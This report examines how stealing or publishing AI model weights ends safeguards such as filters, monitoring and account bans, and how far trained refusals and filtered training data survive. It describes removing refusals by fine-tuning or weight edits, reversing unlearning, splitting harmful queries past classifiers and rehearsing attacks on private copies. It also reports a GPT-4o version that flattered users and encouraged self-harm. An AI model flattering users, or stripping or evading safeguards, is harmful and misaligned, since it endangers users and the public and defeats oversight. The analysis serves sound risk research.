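# Stolen and published AI model weights as an irreversible loss of safeguards

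## What does a developer control by keeping a model's weights?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. They set how strongly each small calculating unit in a network acts on the others, and together they determine what the model puts out for a given input. Computers, rather than engineers, set the weights during training. They run the network over huge amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly after each round, so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The finished weights are stored as a file. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

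Anyone with the file, the software to load it and enough computing hardware can run the model, which takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. In August 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a model called *gpt-oss-120b* for download. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives its size as 117 billion parameters (for present purposes, weights), which fit into a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The file is therefore no larger than about 80 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap portable drive. Larger models need several chips, which a user can buy or rent from a cloud company. Copying a leading model costs almost nothing, even though making one is extremely expensive.

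Anyone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples so that it does one job better or behaves differently. Clare and colleagues mention legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as uses. Developers use the same family of methods for safety. After its main training, a model has wide knowledge but no consistent habit of refusing requests, so the developer trains it on examples of good refusals and rewards the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Someone else with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and with current methods the refusals are fairly easy to remove.

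Companies decide how much of this outsiders can do. Clare and colleagues rank the levels of access, with examples from 2025 and earlier. At the most restrictive level, nobody outside the company can use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. People can use Midjourney's image generator only through a particular application. Customers can also use Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 adds the option of fine-tuning. These are all closed models, whose weights stay on machines that the developer or its hosts run, while customers send in text and get back a result. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 give outsiders more access, because anyone may download the weights. "Open source" is a stricter label that usually also requires published code and a permissive licence, and most downloadable models don't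 meet it.

A GPT-5 customer can fine-tune a model without receiving the resulting weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that the developer can inspect the customer's training examples, reject a suspicious set, and test the model before and after fine-tuning. Customers can change both open-weight and closed models, but the developer is in a position to supervise the change only if the model is closed.

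### A harmful request on a closed service

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help making a virus spread more easily. Safeguards differ from company to company. The Frontier Model Forum describes those its members use or study, and a service with all of them would handle the request roughly as follows.

Users need an account to access the model. The developer can verify their identity, block some regions, limit the number of requests and make it hard for one person to open many accounts. It can also give customers different versions of the model. A verified medical researcher working on vaccines might get one with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, while an anonymous new user gets the standard one.

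The text of the request then goes to a classifier, a program that scores it for danger. Some developers ask another language model a yes-or-no question about whether the request is harmful. Others train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but usually costs less to run. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples it generated from written rules about permitted and restricted content. By the Forum's account, they withstood universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards for all kinds of requests, over thousands of hours of attacks by human testers. The simpler kind of classifier is much more likely to miss a harmful question when a user splits it into harmless-looking pieces or spreads the pieces over several accounts.

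If the request gets through, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. It may also give little useful help if the developer removed the relevant material from the training text. While the model generates an answer, small detectors called probes can check its internal calculations for patterns associated with harmful content. Another classifier checks the answer as it comes out, and the service can cut the answer off partway.

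If all of these safeguards fail and the answer reaches the user, the developer can still detect the failure and restore protection. The service may have a log of the exchange. Staff can search old logs for patterns that the live filters missed and review the cases that the filters flagged as doubtful. The developer can end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. It can also work out how the request got past the filters and retrain them so that the same trick fails next time.

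Attackers can get past these layers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. Clare and colleagues plot what looks like the same evidence, which is developers' own figures on prompt injection for models released up to August 2025. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often a person who asks for help with a virus would get it. Still, a closed service does not prevent all misuse, and its main advantage is that the developer can respond after something has gone wrong.

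*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a closed model and an open-weight model from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it released the weights. The model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time of the paper, and OpenAI could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch to it.

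### The same request on a private copy

If the asker has the weights, whether from a download page or from a thief, he or she can load them onto a rented machine and type the same question.

| Safeguard | Kind | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Access-tied | There is no account |
| Input filter and probes | Access-tied | Absent unless the holder installs them |
| Trained refusal, missing knowledge | Trained-in | Present at the start; the holder can try to train around it |
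| Output filter | Access-tied | Absent unless the holder installs one |
| Logs and human review | Access-tied | The developer sees nothing |
| Ban, patch, withdrawal | Access-tied | The developer cannot impose any of them |

An access-tied safeguard works only while the developer runs the model, whereas a trained-in safeguard is part of the weights and is copied with them. This division roughly follows *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, in which the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, separates defences inside the model from "scaffolding" around it and from procedures such as customer checks. Some measures don't fit the division neatly. An audit before release, for instance, is a procedure, but its findings stand no matter who later holds the weights.

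OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. It also tells businesses that they may have to build extra safeguards to match the ones on OpenAI's own service. Many will, because they have their own reasons to filter outputs, as a bank does when it runs an open-weight model for its customers. A developer can help by publishing a filter along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues observe that a holder with bad intentions can trivially switch it off. Access-tied safeguards can therefore be restored on a private copy only if the holder chooses to restore them, and the holders who cause the most concern are the least likely to do so.

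On a closed service, every failed attempt to get past the model's safeguards leaves a record and puts the user's account at risk, which limits how many attempts a user can make. Someone with a private copy can make thousands, limited only by computing time. The copy may also weaken the service it came from. Clare and colleagues note that attackers can use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed models, where monitoring and restrictions on users make flaws harder to find. A stolen copy would be the same model as the developer's, so the thief could rehearse attacks on it in private before trying them on the developer's filters.

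Many people, however, want a private copy because nobody monitors it. Users who run a model on their own machine need not send sensitive data to an outside company, and logging on a closed service is itself a privacy problem, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. Researchers can also examine a downloaded model far more closely than one they reach through an API. These benefits and the danger both arise because the developer no longer controls access to the model.

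### All safeguards, one event, no return

The case for treating weights as special rests on the claim that theft and publication each end all access-tied safeguards in a single event that nobody can reverse. Weight theft here means unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them. Publication is the developer's own decision to let anyone download them. Both lead to loss of control of the weights, which means that someone outside the developer's control holds a usable copy. (Researchers also use "loss of control" for a different worry, an AI system that no human can steer any longer.) The claim has three parts, that all access-tied safeguards end, that they end in a single event, and that nobody can reverse the loss, and any one of these could be false even if the other two were true.

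The phrase "all safeguards" is true only of the copy. The filters on the developer's own service keep running after a theft, and ordinary customers may notice nothing. The phrase also leaves out safeguards trained into the model, and how much protection the copy loses depends heavily on how well those hold up. If the holder can strip them in an afternoon, losing every safeguard that depends on controlling access is nearly the same as losing every safeguard. But the copy keeps some worthwhile protection if the model never learned a dangerous subject and determined retraining fails to teach it.

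Nuclear engineers have a term for "one event", the cliff edge effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its 2022 glossary as an instance of severely abnormal conditions caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of ..." after a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input value. The glossary is an interim edition, but it includes only terms that the IAEA's published standards or guidance already define.

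Losing control of a model's weights differs from a repairable failure, and a household freezer illustrates the difference. When the door seal wears, frost builds up and the electricity bill rises, but the owner can fit a new seal and the food is unharmed. If the temperature instead rises the last couple of degrees to thawing, the fish spoils, even though that rise is no larger than many before it, and repairing the freezer won't make the fish edible again.

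Theft fits the definition fairly well. The small deviation might be one stolen password or one badly set permission, and after it no safeguard tied to access works on the copy. Publication fits less well because a company publishes weights on purpose, usually after months of preparation, so the change is abrupt but its cause is not a small slip. A theft can also stop halfway. An intruder who has to move a very large file out of a watched network may get caught with an unusable part of it, in which case the developer had time to act. The definition also includes the word "severely", and whether the new condition is severe depends on what the model can do. The loss of a feeble model is an abrupt change that does little harm.

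The nuclear term does not support the claim of "no return", because the IAEA definition covers how suddenly and how badly conditions change but leaves open whether they can change back. The claim that the loss is permanent therefore needs separate evidence. Clare and colleagues state that no one can roll back all existing copies of a published model, although removing it from the big hosting sites makes it harder for casual users to get. A thief may hold only one copy and have reasons to keep it secret, so reversing a theft depends on whether anyone could find that copy and be sure it was the last. The UK AI Security Institute also lists ways to make a lost model matter less, such as releasing a safer replacement so that the old one falls out of use. That may reduce the harm a good deal, but it does not restore the developer's filters on the old file, which still runs on the holder's machine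 as before.

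## Which safeguards disappear, and which survive?

Safeguards that depend on controlling access to a model stop applying to a copy as soon as an outsider holds it. Other protections can remain, both in the weights and in obstacles outside the model, but how long they last varies widely. Trained refusal lasts until somebody removes it, which is usually easy. A model that never learned how dangerous viruses work may continue to lack that knowledge for as long as its holder lacks good training material.

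| Safeguard | Outcome for the copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters, monitoring | Gone at once | They run on the developer's machines, or the holder can switch them off |
| Account bans, rate limits | Gone at once | The holder needs no account |
| Forced patches, withdrawal | Gone at once | The developer cannot reach the copy |
| Trained refusal | Removable with effort | A little more training, or a direct edit of the weights, undoes it |
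| Knowledge suppressed after training | Removable with effort | The knowledge is still in the weights and comes back with more training |
| Knowledge never learned | Partly durable | The holder must find the material and teach it, or supply it with each question |
| Computing cost | Partly durable | Large models need several expensive chips, though anyone with money can rent them |
| Defences outside the model, such as screening of DNA orders | Partly durable | They act on what people do with an answer, whichever model gave it |

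Filters, bans and patches stop working once other people can run the model without its developer. Researchers have looked for ways to keep a model tied to its developer even when others hold most of it. Casper and colleagues describe three: keeping some layers of the network on the developer's server, locking the model to particular hardware, and encrypting it so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. If one worked, someone who copied the file would still lack something needed to run it. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and hardware locks require specialised chips. Current encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

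### What a model does once the refusals are gone

Developers of leading open-weight models usually rely on trained refusal, so the danger of a copy depends heavily on how much harmful help the refusals were preventing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The ideal test would compare a model's answers to realistic questions about weapons with experts' answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one would be dangerous, so they multiplied two easier measurements.

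Dombrowski and colleagues score a model by multiplying two numbers. The first is its accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but people who can answer them tend to know things that would also help with a weapon. The second is the compliance rate, the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers had a language model write 1,111 of these harmful questions and used another to judge the replies. A model that gets 80% of the WMDP questions right and answers 5% of the harmful ones scores 0.04. If it loses its refusals and answers all the harmful questions, it scores 0.80. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap".

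They removed refusals by training the models on a few dozen examples and, separately, by editing the weights directly without training. The table gives their biology results for the direct edit, except for the two models marked with an asterisk, where the edit failed and the results come from the short training run instead. The scores come from multiplying their published figures.

| Model | WMDP accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance without refusals | Score before and after |
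|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B* | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B* | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 |
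| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 100% | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 |

Accuracy hardly changed when the refusals were removed, because the models already had the knowledge and safety training had only taught them to withhold it. Larger models contain more knowledge, so removing their refusals makes more of it available, and Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the original and modified models widens with size. The gap is wider for the largest models than for the smallest, but it doesn't grow at every step. It is smaller for the 70B Llama than for the 8B one, because the 70B model already answered nearly a fifth of the harmful questions as released. The small Qwen models already answered about three-quarters of them, so there were few refusals to remove, and the training meant to remove them made the smallest model less compliant and less accurate.

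The training run usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage in the larger models. The direct edit caused almost no such damage, so an attacker can make a model obedient with little loss of quality.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained the 8B Llama on 50 harmless examples, its compliance with harmful biology questions rose from zero to 74%. Many examples in that dataset were themselves polite refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own work and shares the result may therefore unintentionally pass on a model with much weaker refusals than the one it downloaded.

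These scores don't measure the chance that somebody gets a working weapon. The harmful questions test whether a model answers, while accuracy was measured on different, harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues admit that a model may be less accurate on the harmful ones. Multiple-choice accuracy also overstates what weak models know. Blind guessing among four answers gets 25%, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The smallest Llama's 57% may owe more to such shortcuts than to knowledge of biology. The jump in compliance is more reliable, and it took only a few dozen examples and a single machine with eight high-end chips. A holder with little money can therefore remove refusals, but this result doesn't show how much more a rich one could get out of the same model.

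Many people with open-weight models don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. A thief with the only outside copy of a closed model would have to remove the safeguards alone, unless the stolen version already lacked them. OpenAI, for example, has used a "helpful-only" version of o3, one of its closed models, without the usual refusals for its own tests.

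### Why safeguards added after training come off

Researchers have tried to make trained-in safeguards tamper-resistant, or hard to undo by further training. One family of methods, called unlearning, tries to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model rather than only train it to refuse. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other people attacked the same methods, the best held for only several hundred steps (a step is one round of small adjustments to the weights). The *International AI Safety Report* update cites work in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

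The likely reason is that training a finished model a little further rarely changes what it knows. It adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which a little more training in the other direction removes. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal calculations whenever a dangerous subject comes up. It did well against hostile prompts, but it quickly stopped working when they trained the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text containing no dangerous biology.

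Methods that keep safeguards in place longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them. Casper and colleagues doubt that any method can be permanent. They argue that anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's safeguards with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of both.

### Leaving the knowledge out

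A developer can instead try to stop a model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology in a controlled experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This step cleared about 92% of documents and took almost no computing. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. The researchers used it to score each document and removed any that scored above a set threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

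Then they trained new models from scratch, one on all the text and others on the filtered text, each for a total of 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the two filtered models in the main comparison, they filtered most of the text with the keyword list alone and dropped every document it caught, about 8.4% of the total, including harmless biology. They used the classifier for only one of the two models, during a shorter final phase of training, where it let them keep some of the harmless documents the list had caught.

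The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they scored each answer without being shown the alternatives. On other subjects, they did as well as the model trained on the unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models would stay ignorant by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge.

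Still, the attack was small. It ran for about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues say that this is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect finding good text to be harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in. A collection that really taught weapons work would need experts willing to write it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the safeguard holds up against someone with a few chips and no experts, but weak evidence that it holds up against a government laboratory, which may have both the experts and the documents.

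A holder can also get around the gaps in a filtered model's knowledge without retraining it, by supplying the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped that, but no combination of defences worked against attackers who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

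How much this matters depends on what the holder could have done without the model. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so a model that only repeats it adds little. But a model may be able to explain the paper or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for information in their own field better than outsiders do. A model with no background in a subject might also search badly, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

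Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. It seems able to remove a whole field of precise knowledge, such as the details of certain viruses. It has done little to stop models from being rude or trying to help with crimes, perhaps because neither requires specific facts. Computer security is an awkward case because attacking and defending software take largely the same knowledge, so a developer that filtered it out would lose paying customers. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would be harder to reverse than a lack of knowledge, but found no convincing gain over filtering alone.

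### A disappointing result for gpt-oss

OpenAI also left some biology data out of gpt-oss's training, but the effect was hard to detect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused its existing filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same cut that performed about equally well on general tests. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

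The two results can be reconciled. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject, whereas the measure that Wallace and colleagues compared was closer to halving it. If important facts appear in many documents, a model can learn them from the half that remains. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini was also much less controlled, because they are separate products and any difference in how OpenAI built them could hide an effect of the data. O'Brien and colleagues changed the training text and kept the design and the amount of training the same. Their result is better evidence that filtering can work, but it comes from a small model that was weak even for its size. The gpt-oss result is a warning that a company may say it filtered its data and still publish a model with knowledge of the subject.

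Wallace and colleagues conclude from their comparison that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on biology text again. But they didn't test whether restoring the filtered documents would make the model more dangerous, and they list that possibility among their study's limitations.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering poses a problem for developers of closed models too, because a vaccine laboratory may need exactly the virology that the developer would keep from everyone else. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would cost far too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get several models from one training run. The method adds modules to the network and controls which parts change during training, so that what the model learns about virology,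 for example, collects in the virology module. Removing that module removes the ability, and the remaining model behaves roughly like one trained with the virology text filtered out.

They tested the method on made-up stories and on realistic material from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Removing a module disabled the intended ability and left the others in place. It was also harder to train the ability back into the stripped model than into models that had gone through unlearning after training. But others have easily reversed unlearning, so that is a low bar, and the comparison doesn't show how a stripped model would hold up against a large, prolonged attack.

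How much protection remains in a lost copy depends on which parts of the model went with it. A developer that publishes the model without its virology module has published something close to a filtered model. A thief who copies all the files gets the module too and can use it without any training. The method would help against theft only if the developer stored the dangerous modules more securely than the rest, which seems feasible, since few customers need them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for closed services, in which the weights lack the sensitive knowledge and only trusted users can connect the model to a database that contains it. A thief would then have to steal the database as well.

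### Testing a model as its holder could make it

A developer learns little about how dangerous a lost copy would be by testing the model in its released form. The 8B Llama looked almost perfectly safe in that kind of test, but after one edit it answered 98% of harmful biology questions. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested gpt-oss by acting as the attacker before OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who has technical skill and good software, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers, to bring refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and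 specialist material, and another to break into computer systems.

The altered model did much better on biology than the released model. The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused them all. The altered model beat the approximate score of human experts on the same questions. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically to do that. Compared with a version of o3 that had no refusals, it scored one point higher on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the team's other biology tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, the two performed about equally well.

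In computer security, the extra training achieved almost nothing. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That might suit someone searching published code for flaws, but not someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. In biology, by contrast, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. This evidence suggests that a holder gets largely what the model could already do, plus better tools, and that extra training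 does not easily supply general skill the model lacked.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level in biology, chemistry or computer security, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards making a known threat. OpenAI also considered the comparison with other open-weight models when deciding to publish.

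This is a much better way to judge a release than counting refusals, but it can underestimate the danger. The team had fairly little specialist data and used simple tools around the model, and a real attacker might have more data and better tools. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can also apply the training methods and tools of 2027 to the same file, and the developer can't reverse the release. A passing result therefore means that a strong team failed to make the model very dangerous with the methods available in summer 2025.

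gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues (2026) knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. More recently, Zhang (2026) argued in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should state in advance what kind of attacker they are testing against, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. He suggests describing the attacker under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

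The attackers in these studies differ widely under those headings. Dombrowski and colleagues modelled someone with a few dozen examples and one rented machine. O'Brien and colleagues allowed two chips for less than a day, but gave the attacker ready-made text that would be costly to assemble. Wallace and colleagues allowed millions of dollars and the skills of a leading company. None of them gave the attacker years to work or the records of a weapons programme. The most informative test would be an attack on the scale of OpenAI's against a large, capable model whose developer had filtered its training text as strictly as O'Brien and colleagues did. None of these studies ran that test, so any estimate of how well filtering would hold up in a leading model is extrapolated from a small one.

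### Obstacles that don't depend on the weights

Some obstacles remain because they were never part of the model. Running or altering a large model takes expensive hardware. With eight high-end chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could retrain the 405B Llama only in compressed form. That requirement would deter a curious teenager but hardly a company or a state, and a criminal group could rent the chips. For a holder with little money, the cost of computing limits how many copies they can run at once more than whether they can run one. That cost also tends to fall, which makes it a poor safeguard for a file that lasts indefinitely.

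Defences that act after a model has given its advice are more promising. A person following a model's instructions for making a virus may need to order DNA from a company that produces it, and that company can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. This check works equally well whether the advice came from a closed service, a stolen copy or a textbook. The *International AI Safety Report* update calls measures of this kind societal resilience and treats them as the outermost layer of protection. Screening helps only with threats that require an order, and only if the available suppliers do it. There is no equivalent check on someone who uses a model's advice to write a fraudulent email.

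Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in such defences because they expect that even small open-weight models may reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues. They also expect developers to need new ways to stop users from tuning models for dangerous tasks. So far, though, protections outside the model have an advantage because whoever holds the model cannot train them away.

### How far "all" is true

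Once a model's weights are stolen or published, every safeguard that depends on controlling access stops working on the copy. This is true of all models in use today. Trained refusals remain at first, but a holder who wants to can soon remove nearly all of them, cheaply and with little damage to the model. A risk assessment should therefore give refusals some credit against careless or casual users and almost none against a determined one.

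"Irreversible loss" is too strong a description when a model never learned the dangerous knowledge. Strict filtering of training data has kept dangerous biology out of a small model, even under an attack that would have defeated any safeguard added after training. This protects against holders who lack experts and good material. But it covers only one field, fails when the holder supplies the missing text, and has not been tested against a well-funded attacker in a leading model. Few developers publish enough about their filtering for outsiders to judge it, so the sensible default is to assume that whoever holds a stolen or published model can use all the knowledge in it, unless the developer has attacked its own model at a stated budget and shown otherwise.

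## Can the loss be undone or limited afterwards?

People who call the loss of a model's weights irreversible may mean that nobody can delete every copy, that nobody can close off wide access, or that nobody can repair the harm done with the model. Once a model is published, it is almost certainly impossible to delete every copy. Access is a matter of degree, since a model that anyone can find in a minute reaches far more people than one that circulates on obscure file-sharing networks, even if neither ever disappears. Whether harm can be repaired depends on what people do with the model. A company with a backup can restore files that an attacker wiped, but it can't make leaked medical records secret again.

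Harm can also be permanent when the developer never loses the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with an older one, which protected users from then on but did not undo any harm the flattering version had already caused.

### Closed models that developers withdrew

The clearest recent case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 as its most powerful public model. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day. Sorting the users of a shared cloud service by nationality was impractical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend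 open weights*. The government later lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access, as Zafar (2026) reported on 1 July in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

The withdrawal therefore took hours, and Anthropic could reverse it when the order ended. This mattered because the order may have been a mistake. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. About 100 computer security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the ban because it took the best models away from defenders. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software also risked losing service. A closed model can be withdrawn for bad reasons as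 easily as for good ones, and many people prefer open weights because nobody can switch them off.

Had the order concerned gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have deleted its own download page, but not the copies that people already had.

Withdrawing a closed model doesn't recover everything either. Customers keep its answers and can train another model on them, which is called distillation. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If the accusation is true, some of Fable's abilities are now in published weights that Anthropic can't withdraw, although a distilled model is an imitation and Fable's own weights never left Anthropic.

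### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other without needing a central server, so Meta could not stop the sharing by having a single machine shut down.

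Meta asked Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub to remove copies of the weights and tools for downloading them. This made LLaMA a little harder to find, but the torrent kept working. By mid-March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published free software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

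The second leak began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The file was a quantised copy, compressed by storing each weight less precisely. Mistral didn't demand its removal, and Mensch joked that the uploader might consider crediting the company. Other users converted the file into a form that was easier to fine-tune and published their own variants.

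Meta and Mistral had each given copies of their model to a limited group on conditions, and in each case one person who ignored the conditions was enough to make the model public. Neither case shows what an all-out effort at containment could achieve, because Meta wanted many researchers to have LLaMA anyway and Mistral had little to lose from the spread of an old model. Nobody has publicly traced a major disaster to either leak, but both models were weak by 2026 standards, so their history is poor evidence about what would follow the leak of a strong one.

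### What the partial remedies reach

Removing a model from the large hosting sites mainly affects people who would use it only if it were easy to get. The faster a site acts, the fewer copies will already have been downloaded. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), became available on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026. By 6 September, Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. Some of those were probably repeat or automated downloads, so fewer people than that have a copy. The page also listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones, which the site would have to find and remove as well.

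*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes hosting platforms and the companies that run models for others as the main remaining points of control once a developer has published its weights. These companies can check who their customers are and monitor what they do. A platform can also decline to host a dangerous variant, such as one modified to stop refusing harmful requests, before it becomes popular.

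Licences and court orders work on holders whom a court can identify and who have something to lose. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, GLM-5.3's licence requires certain operators with revenue above a set threshold to undergo a security review by Z.ai before they may sell access to the model. That could influence a large hosting company, but it won't influence a criminal who runs the model privately. The terms can also fail to reach law-abiding users, since Tse and colleagues note that people who upload altered versions don't reliably keep the original restrictions. LLaMA's licence was much stricter than GLM-5.3's, but it did not stop the leak. It is also legally unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because a computer rather than a human author sets the numbers.

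Fingerprints and watermarks help people trace the origin of a model or its output. A fingerprint in the weights lets an investigator recognise that a renamed, altered file descends from a particular model. An output watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text or images that a detector can find. Mensch said the leaked Mistral file carried a watermark. If a developer gives each customer a slightly different mark, the mark can identify the customer whose copy leaked, which may deter careless or disloyal recipients. The mark can't stop anyone from running the file. Tse and colleagues add that a holder can defeat both kinds of mark with some effort, so they work best against people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them. They may be most useful for helping hosting sites recognise copies uploaded under new names.

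Cloud companies could refuse to run a stolen or banned model, and this would matter more for large models than for small ones. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that running GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, and calls the hardware requirement brutal. The requirement is brutal for a hobbyist, but three rented chips of the kind that can hold gpt-oss-120b have about that much memory. To refuse, a cloud company would have to know what its customer was running, which is hard to tell from outside and which customers pay to keep private. A state or large company with its own chips would not need a cloud provider. Pressure on cloud companies is therefore likely to limit how many people run a very large model, and at what scale, but not to stop the richest holders.

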